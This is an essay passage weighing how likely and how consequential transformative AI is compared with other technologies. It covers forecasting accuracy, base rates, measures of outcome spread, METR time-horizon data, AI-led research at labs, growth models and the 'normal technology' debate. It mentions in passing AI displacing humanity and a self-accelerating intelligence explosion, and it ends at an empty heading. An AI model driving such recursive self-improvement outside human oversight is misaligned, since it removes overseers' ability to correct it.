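In one study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, specialists did better than other well-informed people on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on border changes. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked both groups which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the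 answers by the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so zero is perfect. On nuclear weapons the specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. The specialists also beat a formula that used the actual frequency of such changes, known only in hindsight. On borders the specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092.

Some forecasts 25 years ahead are better than guesswork, though Tetlock's study was small, with only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. He also picked slow-moving subjects with known causes to give the forecasters a fair chance. Of all the answers, 65% were zero, and the answer scale rose in steps of ten percentage points, so forecasters could not record a difference between 1% and 4%. Much of the argument about unprecedented events is about probabilities in that range.

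Forecasting tournaments improve on surveys by scoring forecasters and rewarding accuracy. But *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) points out that most questions in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project were about events only one to six months ahead. People who forecast well over six months may not do so over 20 years, and a prize that is 20 years away is a weak incentive.

### Listing the obstacles

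A forecaster can estimate timing with a roadmap, which is a list of the problems still to be solved. For each problem, the forecaster asks whether anyone knows a way to attack it and how long the necessary experiments would take. Karnofsky relied on this method most, using his advisers' list of open problems in AI.

A great many breakthroughs would be needed if each intellectual skill, such as reading papers, choosing questions or designing experiments, required its own algorithm, but far fewer might be enough if a few general methods covered most of these skills. Karnofsky thought neither neuroscience nor AI research had settled the question, though he saw recent progress in deep learning as evidence for general methods.

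One item on the advisers' list was unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data that nobody has labelled. They said it might prove very hard and slow the whole field down. Large language models now learn mostly from unlabelled text. The advisers had identified a real obstacle, but they couldn't tell from that how long it would last.

One strength of this method is that evidence can count against its conclusions. Karnofsky wrote that a longer and more varied list could have lowered his estimate to far below 10%. A fair comparison with nanotechnology and the biology of ageing would need equally good lists for those fields, drawn up by people who know them as well as his advisers knew AI.

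### How past forecasts turned out

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of technologists later judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than 50%. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, but could not explain why.

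Much of the success of forecasts about computing could come from the steady improvement of chips, which made it easy to extrapolate. Forecasting which mental tasks computers will be able to do is a different problem from forecasting that they will get cheaper. Forecasts about AI may still deserve more trust than forecasts about medicine or energy, but the record in computing is limited evidence for that.

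Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate over longer horizons. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, so there is no simple correction, such as adding ten years to every date.

Muehlhauser doubted that anyone could learn much from such records. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer counts. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, and often nobody had planned to check the results. According to *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (Linch, 2022), the blogger Dan Luu was harsher. Luu scored past futurists, found their record quite bad, and took this as evidence against present attempts to foresee problems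 decades away.

### Cultured meat and a broad cancer drug

Karnofsky gave each of his two contrast cases a 5% chance or less of happening by 2036, and both are at least clear enough to check. The first was that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat. Singapore allowed the first sale of cultured chicken in 2020, and US regulators cleared two companies in 2023, but cultured meat is still rare and doesn't seriously compete with ordinary meat.

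The second was a drug as effective against many cancers as Gleevec is against one form of leukaemia. Immunotherapy has probably come closest. In 2017 US regulators approved the antibody pembrolizumab for tumours with certain genetic defects, wherever in the body they arise. It treats many kinds of cancer, but too many patients don't respond for it to match Gleevec.

Both forecasts look sound after ten years, but this is weak support for Karnofsky's judgement. Even if each event had really had a 50% chance of happening over the 20 years, spread evenly, the chance that neither had happened by now would be about half.

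### How much proof should an extreme forecast need?

Many people find forecasts of transformative AI too wild to believe without overwhelming evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tried to make this reaction precise. He suggested that a claim feels too wild when some simple way of looking at it makes it very improbable. For example, most start-ups don't become the next Google, so a founder needs unusual evidence to expect that theirs will.

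The burden of proof then depends on the starting probability. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how much likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Moving from the 7% base rate to 10% takes evidence only about 1.6 times likelier if a transformation is coming, while moving from 0.4% to 10% takes evidence 28 times likelier. The base rate also covers every possible cause of a transformation. If AI and the seven developments on Karnofsky's list shared the 7% equally, each would start below 1%, and a 10% estimate for any one of them would require evidence about 13 times likelier if the claim were true. That is a real burden, but a few good pieces of evidence could meet it.

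Karnofsky thought the burden of proof should be reasonably high but not extreme. He gave little weight to the history of AI hype, because the worst overconfidence dates from 1956 to 1973 and researchers have mostly been more careful since. He gave more weight to the steadiness of economic growth over the past two centuries, which made him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. He also rejected a lazy argument for his own side, that being unable to prove a probability is very low is a reason to think it is fairly high.

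Very low forecasts need strong justification too. Setting aside differences in dates and definitions, moving from Davidson's 8% to the 0.4% of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would require evidence about 22 times more likely if AGI were not coming than if it were. Decades of failure to build AGI are not evidence that strong. In Davidson's model, a probability much below 5% by 2036 requires having believed, before AI research began, that building AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

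## How should the spread between best and worst outcomes be measured?

Two developments can be equally likely, near and large, and still give people different reasons to care about them. Suppose one technology is sure to double everyone's income, while another is as likely to ruin the world as to make it ten times richer. The first gives people a reason to hurry, since each year of delay is a year without the extra income. The second also gives them a reason to find out what separates the good outcome from the bad one. The comparison test therefore includes spread as a separate condition. Whether anyone can influence the outcome is a question about leverage, not spread.

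Karnofsky spoke of the best and worst "imaginable" outcomes but did not say how to measure the distance between them. There are at least three ways to do it, and they can rank the same two developments in opposite orders.

### Putting a number on a future

Measuring the spread requires a scale of value. *Better Futures*, an essay series by William MacAskill (2025), partly written with Fin Moorhouse, defines one using gambles. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. To value any other future, we find the gamble between these two that is exactly as good as getting that future for certain. If a guaranteed future is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, its value is 0.3.

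Many moral views fit this scale, but some don't, because they hold that certain futures can't be compared. People can also agree on every fact about a future and still give it very different values. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace. Many of us would put that close to 1, but someone who thinks value grows in proportion to the number of flourishing lives might put it close to 0, since a galaxy full of such lives could be billions of times better.

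### Three measures

The gap between the best and worst imaginable outcomes is the simplest measure because it needs no probabilities, but this also means it gives a one-in-a-billion disaster as much weight as an even chance of one. It would be good enough if the future were almost certain to be either wonderful or worthless, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that likely futures may divide roughly in this way. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against this, because a dictator with permanent control of the world could build a society of almost any quality, and rival groups may share out the future's resources and use them well or badly. If that's right, we can infer little from the two extremes about what is likely to happen between them.

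A second measure takes the gap between plausible outcomes, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. It leaves out the worst 10% and the best 10% of the probability, which excludes far-fetched outcomes but can also exclude the ones people worry about most. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers to assume machines would one day outperform human workers at every task, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median probability for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5%. For someone who gave that answer, extinction lies below the 10th percentile and is left out of the measure, but it is included for the 38% of researchers who answered 10% or more. Two people who answer 9% and 10% can therefore get very different spreads.

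The measured spread also depends on the end date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progress is rapid, the median estimate was 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so the 10th-percentile outcome would include such a catastrophe only at the later date.

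The top of the range is just as sensitive to the choice of percentile. In a toy model from MacAskill and Moorhouse, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, but one at the 90th is worth only about 0.09, because a low score on any one factor makes the whole product small.

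The third measure is variance, the average squared distance from the mean, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the outcomes. Variance doesn't exclude outcomes beyond an arbitrary cut-off, but a forecaster has to supply a value and a probability for every outcome, which requires a lot of guessing for an unprecedented technology.

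Variance also doesn't measure whether the outcome is likely to be good or bad. If extinction and the best feasible future were the only possibilities, the standard deviation would be 0.5 at even odds and 0.3 if extinction were 90% likely, so someone who moved from the first estimate to the second would report a smaller spread despite being more pessimistic. A high variance is therefore a sign that much remains undecided rather than of danger.

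### Expected stakes

A wide spread matters little if the development almost certainly won't arrive in time. We can combine the two by defining expected stakes as

expected stakes = probability of arrival within the window × value gap if it arrives.

Karnofsky weighed AI's stakes against its 10% chance in roughly this way. Expected stakes differ from expected value. For example, a development equally likely to add or subtract 50 points has an expected value of zero, but its best and worst outcomes are 100 points apart.

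The choice of measure can reverse a ranking, as two invented developments show. Let extinction be worth 0 points and the best feasible future 100, and give each development a 10% chance of arriving within the window. If it arrives, the possible results are:

- Development A has a 5% chance of extinction (0 points), a 20% chance of 50 points, a 50% chance of 60, a 20% chance of 70 and a 5% chance of the best feasible future (100).
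- Development B has an even chance of 35 points or 75 points.

| Measure of the gap | Gap, A | Gap, B | Expected stakes, A | Expected stakes, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best outcome | 100 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 20 | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 17.3 | 20 | 1.7 | 2 |

A's spread is two and a half times B's by the full range, half of B's by the percentile gap, and slightly smaller than B's by the standard deviation. Suppose A's chance of extinction rises from 5% to 9%, the median and mean answers in the survey by Grace and colleagues, and the chance of its middle outcome falls by the same amount. The percentile gap stays at 20, although extinction is now nearly twice as likely. The standard deviation rises to 20.8, which is higher than B's.

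I don't think any of the three is right for every purpose. The percentile gap is the least suitable here because the comparison is largely about rare extremes. When nobody can supply a full distribution, it is probably best to name the best and worst plausible outcomes and give a probability for each.

### When the worst cases are equal

AI, an engineered pandemic and perhaps a nuclear war could each cause human extinction. If so, their worst outcomes are equally bad, and the comparison depends on how likely each is to cause extinction and how good its other outcomes are. When two developments each carry a 1% risk of extinction, but one would otherwise end poverty and the other would otherwise change nothing, the first has the larger spread. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a related point about AI, that scenarios with the same probability of doom can differ greatly in economic growth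 and welfare.

The worst outcomes of AI and of a pandemic may not be equally bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse count an outcome as extinction only if no morally valuable successor replaces humanity. AI systems that displaced us might conceivably have lives worth living, whereas a virus would leave nothing comparable behind. Some futures could also be worse than extinction, with suffering on an astronomical scale. A permanent tyranny or a badly designed AI might lead to one, but it is hard to see how a pandemic would.

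### Developments with no upside

A pandemic or a nuclear war is a one-sided development, because its worst case is terrible and its best case is that nothing happens. The spread for such developments runs from extinction to the world's present course. A two-sided development could also improve on that course, so its spread can extend to the best feasible future.

How much this matters depends on the value of our present course. MacAskill expects that if humanity survives this century, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. On that view, the full gap is more than ten times as wide as the one-sided gap. If our present course is instead 90% as good as the best feasible future, the two gaps are nearly equal. So whether pandemics can match AI despite having no upside depends partly on a moral question, which can't be answered by forecasting.

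One-sided developments also need a careful definition of arrival, because the arrival and the bad outcome are nearly the same event. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills everyone. If "arrival" means the pandemic itself, the expected stakes are 1% of the gap between the best and worst outcomes. If it means the ability to make the pathogen, arrival may be close to certain, and the full-range measure then gives stakes about 100 times as large for the same danger. Expected loss is a safer measure, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines as the probability of the event times the average loss if it happens. The formula doesn't settle how much humanity's future is worth.

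In practice, nobody loses anything when a pandemic is averted except the effort of preventing it, whereas stopping a two-sided technology also means giving up its benefits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper by Bostrom, stresses that a world without superintelligent AI is far from safe, since about 170,000 people die every day.

### How long the outcome lasts

So far the value of an outcome has been a single number, which doesn't show how long the outcome lasts. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) splits the value of an event into three factors. Significance is the average value a state of affairs adds per unit of time. Persistence is how long that state lasts. Contingency is the share of that time that depends on the event, since the state might have existed for some of it anyway.

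In symbols, let *T* be how long the state lasts if the event happens, Δ*T* the extra time due to the event, and Δ*V* the extra value. Then

significance × persistence × contingency = (Δ*V*/Δ*T*) × *T* × (Δ*T*/*T*) = Δ*V*.

In the paper's example, a state of affairs would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. The event makes it exist in all four periods instead of only the second and third. Persistence is 4 periods. Contingency is one half, because two of the four periods are due to the event. Significance is 4.5, the average value of the two added periods (1 and 8). The product of the three is 9, which equals the sum of 1 and 8.

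The framework guards against judging an outcome by how dramatic it looks at its peak. The Black Death had enormous significance while it lasted, yet Muehlhauser found no lasting effect on his measures of human welfare. A less dramatic change could matter more if it led to lock-in, a state of affairs that lasts for a very long time and is hard to reverse. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero but make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. That government would lower the expected value of the future from 99% of its potential to 95%.

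To compare AI with other possible developments, we have to ask whether the effects of each extreme outcome would be permanent and, if not, how long they would last. Even a spectacular income boom is worth only about a decade of extra income if other inventions would have produced it a decade later.

MacAskill and colleagues also offer a version with a fourth factor, the probability that the state comes about. This version fits the comparison test well. They present the framework as a heuristic and warn that, when the factors are uncertain, multiplying their expected values does not in general give the expected value of the event, because the factors may be related. For instance, a very harsh dictatorship might also be short-lived.

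### Silver's chart

A chart in Nate Silver's *On the Edge* suggests that the spread of AI's possible outcomes grows with the size of its impact. In the chart, AI's potential effects, good and bad, become more extreme as the level rises on his Technological Richter Scale. At level 10, AI turns out either very good or very bad, with even odds. If there were no outcomes in between, those odds would give the largest standard deviation possible for those two extremes.

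Mowshowitz accepted the general pattern but disputed the odds. He would be at least 90% confident of a substantially good result if AI stopped at level 7, and at least 70% confident of an extraordinarily good one if it stopped at level 8. He found level 9 almost impossible to picture because he couldn't see what would stop AI there. At level 10 he thought the odds were clearly against humanity. This view is more worrying than Silver's but has a smaller standard deviation, an example of the quirk of variance described earlier.

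The chart is one forecaster's judgement and covers only AI, so it gives no reason to expect the same pattern from other technologies. Nearly free energy, for example, could be as important as agriculture and still turn out well in almost every scenario. The pattern does mean that AI's spread depends heavily on which level AI reaches. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 gave level 10 an average chance of 11% by 2040, so they put most of their probability on lower levels, where Silver expected less extreme outcomes.

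### Is any of this measurable?

Imagining extreme outcomes is an unreliable way to judge them, because nobody has seen human extinction or a best feasible future, and a vivid story can seem more probable than it is. Defenders of the comparison can require a plausible chain of events for each extreme and a probability that a careful forecaster would stand by. This excludes the wilder stories but doesn't account for outcomes that nobody has thought of, and there is no reason to assume that these are equally common for every development.

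A more serious difficulty is that the answer depends on how we value future generations. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) points out that recent defences of longtermism, the view that shaping the far future matters enormously, all appeal to the future's astronomical scale. If future people count, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only existing people, for the sake of argument, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is then often worth accepting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

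Suppose, for illustration, that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,000. The gamble then raises their life expectancy whenever the chance of extinction is below 96%, because extinction would take away 40 years and success would add 960. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who criticised the paper for considering only people alive today, noted that in some of its cases an immediate launch is the best choice even with a 95% chance of doom.

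The defenders' best reply is that AI's spread is wide whether or not future generations are counted. Counting them makes the worst case far worse, but leaving them out still leaves an enormous upside. The choice matters more for one-sided developments. With future generations left out, a pandemic that killed everyone in the example above would take away 40 years of life per person, only 4% of the distance between extinction and AI's best case. Discounting future value similarly reduces the weight of anything permanent. At 2% a year, everything that happens after the first 150 years makes up only about 5% of the total, so a lock-in lasting a million years would count for little more than one lasting two centuries.

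It is also possible that AI has the most vivid extremes because so many people have spent years describing them. Karnofsky had studied AI more closely than rival developments, and thousands of researchers have given numerical estimates for its best and worst cases. A cure for ageing or atom-by-atom manufacturing might seem capable of equally good and bad outcomes after as much study.

There is some evidence that attention doesn't always inflate the probabilities people give to extreme outcomes. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as public interest in AI rose sharply, researchers' mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Their median probability of an extremely good one had already halved, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. But AI's possible extremes were well known long before 2016, so we can learn little from these figures about how estimates change when a neglected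 subject first gets attention. The fair remedy would be to ask one panel the same questions about the good and bad extremes of every development, after briefing its members comparably on each.

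## How does AI itself score?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closest to a panel of this kind, though its members forecast only AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and puts questions every month to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also asks members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. In the eighth round, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be on Silver's scale by 2040, and when AGI would exist. The answers are probably the best single estimate of AI's likelihood and timing, but they predate an autumn of rapid progress.

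### What the panel expects

The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the top three levels. The last two columns cover only the 264 people who answered the question in both 2025 and 2026.

| Group | Level 8 (electricity) | Level 9 (agriculture) | Level 10 (the rise of humans) | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 35% | 24% | 11% | 7.86 | 8.06 |
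| Superforecasters | 34% | 23% | 8.5% | 7.50 | 7.89 |

Experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35%, the same as level 8 alone. In the second round, 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. The public started lower, at 7.18, and rose only to 7.25.

Karnofsky's forecast runs only to 2036. If the yearly chance is constant, the panel's 35% by the end of 2040 implies about 27% by the end of 2036, well above the 10% he gave as a minimum for the full 20 years. The figure for transformative AI as he defines it could be lower, because level 9 includes inventions much smaller than the industrial revolution. It could also be higher, because the panel forecast effects on society, whereas his detailed definition counts AI as soon as it is capable enough, even if those effects have not yet happened.

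The panel was more cautious about AGI. The institute defined it as a system on sale that can outperform nine in ten professionals at 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects agreement by 2050, with a 25% chance of it by 2039, and superforecasters expect it by 2047.

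Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, less than the 35% for levels 9 and 10. One figure is an average and the other comes from medians, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, some panellists seem to think AI could matter as much as agriculture did without outperforming professionals at nearly everything.

### Progress since the survey

One of the panel's short-term forecasts had almost come true before the survey closed. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

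METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in the autumn of 2028.

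METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings may also be easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early gains less impressive, but the best models are now well past that range.

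A more serious limit is that models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then train them by trial and error on huge numbers of problems. When METR set some tasks that depend on judgement, the models designed no new tests of AI that its staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also reports a speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, which may not extend to work that is harder to check.

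AI has made extraordinary progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes hundreds of other important results that leading researchers had pursued for decades. It also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who saw very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. One of Karnofsky's descriptions of transformative AI requires systems that can do *everything* human scientists do in developing a transformative technology. AI can now do one part of that work, solving mathematical problems, as well as anyone, but it is much weaker at choosing what to work on.

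### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research, which matters more for the forecast than mathematics does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task under human supervision, and Claude did no type of task entirely by itself. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how people and AI had done them, and had a separate Claude model rate the degree of automation. Because the ratings come from the kind of system being studied, the steep rise is better evidence than the exact percentage.

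METR, which is independent of Anthropic, spent three months inside the company, as Patel recounts, and saw evidence that the public has not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

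OpenAI's results are also uneven. In September the company announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. People still chose what to work on and which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents needed no help to finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

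The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such data undermine forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that benchmarks suggest models can complete with 80% success to the length they managed in real work inside two companies. The benchmark figure was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He puts OpenAI's real figure at about 12 minutes. This is consistent with success on nearly half of much longer tasks, because an agent can often finish a long job without being reliable at short ones. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to fulfil, which would make AI look worse than it is. Even so, a company can't hand its research over to a system that fails one short task in five.

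The autumn's evidence still points to an earlier date than the panel gave in May. A 27% chance of transformative AI by 2036 now looks low, mainly because AI was doing so little of the relevant research at the start of the year.

### Why growth could accelerate

The case that AI's effects could match industrialisation rests mainly on a feedback loop. An economy can turn part of this year's output into more machines but not into more workers, so each additional machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output. In a standard textbook model where workers earn 60% of all income, doubling the machines with the same workforce raises output by only 32% (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32). If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, the economy could build its own workforce, and doubling the machines would double output.

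That alone wouldn't make growth unusually fast. Suppose a society invests 25% of its output, loses 5% of its machines to wear each year, and gets $1 of output a year from every $3 of machines. Output then grows by 0.25/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year, which is about the world economy's current rate. But in a fully automated economy, better technology permanently raises the growth rate. If new ideas double what each machine produces, growth rises to 11.7% a year, and a second doubling raises it to 28%. In today's economy, the same ideas would make everyone richer, but growth would eventually return to its old rate.

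AI would also do research, which produces new ideas. More output would pay for more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output again. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that a similar loop drove growth for most of history. More people had more ideas, better techniques fed more people, and growth slowly accelerated until richer families began to have fewer children. A richer economy could keep building AI workers, so AI might restart the loop and make it run much faster.

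In a narrower version, which needs no robots or new factories, better AI could improve the software of its successors on existing computers. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion if it keeps accelerating. For that to happen, each doubling of research effort has to at least double what the AI researchers can do. If it yields less because the easy improvements run out, each round adds less than the one before and the process fades.

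### Bottlenecks

Many economists reply that the slowest necessary step sets the pace. If AI did half of the work on a project instantly and people did the rest as before, the project would finish only twice as fast. With 90% automated, it would finish ten times as fast, and improving AI at that 90% could not make it any faster. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a related point about whole economies in 2017. When something becomes very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements matter less. Farming has become far more productive and is now about 1% of the US economy. AI could have the same effect on software and paperwork, and growth would then depend on construction, clinical trials and power lines.

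By the same arithmetic, if Claude had instantly done the 26% of work that Anthropic says it leads, and changed nothing else, research would have gone 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A doubling caused mostly by AI requires a larger speedup, so either Claude also speeds up much of the work it shares with people or METR's central estimate is too high.

If METR is right, a shortage of computing power for experiments limits research less than many economists thought. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued that more AI labour had already doubled the pace of research without hitting this bottleneck, and that this ruled out the strongest bottleneck views. He thought such limits could still appear later, and that an intelligence explosion was "far from inevitable".

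Outside the AI companies, the effects are still small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the US Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three quarters of the extra money went on imports, which add nothing to American output. The estimates leave out any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman thought were beginning to appear but were "debatable and not large".

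Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view on productivity in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that adoption was growing quickly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity probably had older causes. Investors expect much more from AI. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projected that US investment would average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's canal, railway or electrification booms took. But investors have overbuilt before, so the size of this boom doesn't show how much AI will deliver.

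AI therefore meets the size condition only in forecasts. The economic data of 2026 show nothing like an industrial revolution, though data from 1780 might not have shown one either, even though the Industrial Revolution had begun by then.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed argument against expecting AI to have a larger effect than electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control, and they expect its effects to spread at the speed of human institutions. The word doesn't imply a minor effect, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

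"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new methods, the creation of useful products and the spread of those products through society. In slides for a World Bank conference, Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, gave large language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. A major advance in methods can take years to become a dependable product, and decades more to change how people work.

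Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, once owners had rebuilt factories around production lines, reorganised the work and trained people differently. Firms could only learn how to do this by experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, especially in medicine, law and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Hospitals have good reasons to adopt new technology slowly, and those reasons will still apply when models are more capable.

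This also explains why they give little weight to test scores. Passing the bar exam shows knowledge of the law, but the exam leaves out most of what a lawyer does. Much of the knowledge that AI lacks exists only inside organisations, or will exist only after someone has run a trial on real people, and an AI scientist can't run such trials a thousand times faster than a human could. The argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found it strange that GPT-5, a disappointing model, had won them new supporters. By the same reasoning, an impressive model shouldn't drive supporters away.

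*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it doesn't follow that AI is like past technologies. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factory, whereas an AI system able to do most office work could help a firm reorganise itself or could staff a new competitor.

AI companies are also an exception to slow adoption. Their work is mostly software, their staff are eager to automate it and few regulations restrict it. If the share of research that AI leads really rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, the 40-year lag doesn't apply to them. AI could improve itself a great deal before most hospitals move beyond pilot projects.

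The disagreement also depends partly on what counts as the arrival of transformative AI. Under Karnofsky's detailed definition, AI that *could* do the work qualifies before institutions adopt it. Slow adoption is a strong objection only under the short definition, which requires the transition itself. Narayanan and Kapoor have good grounds for expecting the economic effects to take decades, but weaker grounds for doubting that the ability will exist by 2036. They are in effect predicting level 8, which the expert panel also thought the most likely single level.

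### Two forecasts from November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, changed his mind in three months. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason was mathematics. AI is best at well-defined problems that reward persistence and the ability to connect distant ideas, and he thinks AI research contains far more of these than people assume. An AI company is also content with a method that improves models even if nobody understands why it works, whereas mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings. Patel had argued for a year and a half that models are less useful at work because they can't learn on the job, and in *Responding to objections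 to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he maintained this is still true of most office work. But he now thinks AI research can be automated first and that the remaining weaknesses will then disappear quickly. This argument is much weaker if real research depends more on judgement than on well-defined problems.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, isn't convinced that better software on a fixed stock of computers can produce years of progress in months. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

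Erdil took the cautious side in that debate, but his forecast gives little support to anyone who doubts the comparison with AI. If his 50% chance by 2040 is spread evenly over the years, the chance by the end of 2036 is about 39%, almost four times Karnofsky's minimum for the entire window. Both debaters were forecasting something more demanding than transformative AI, so their odds for transformative AI should be at least as high. But they work in or close to the AI industry, where optimism about progress is common, and a forecast that moves by years in a single season may move back.

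### The best and worst cases

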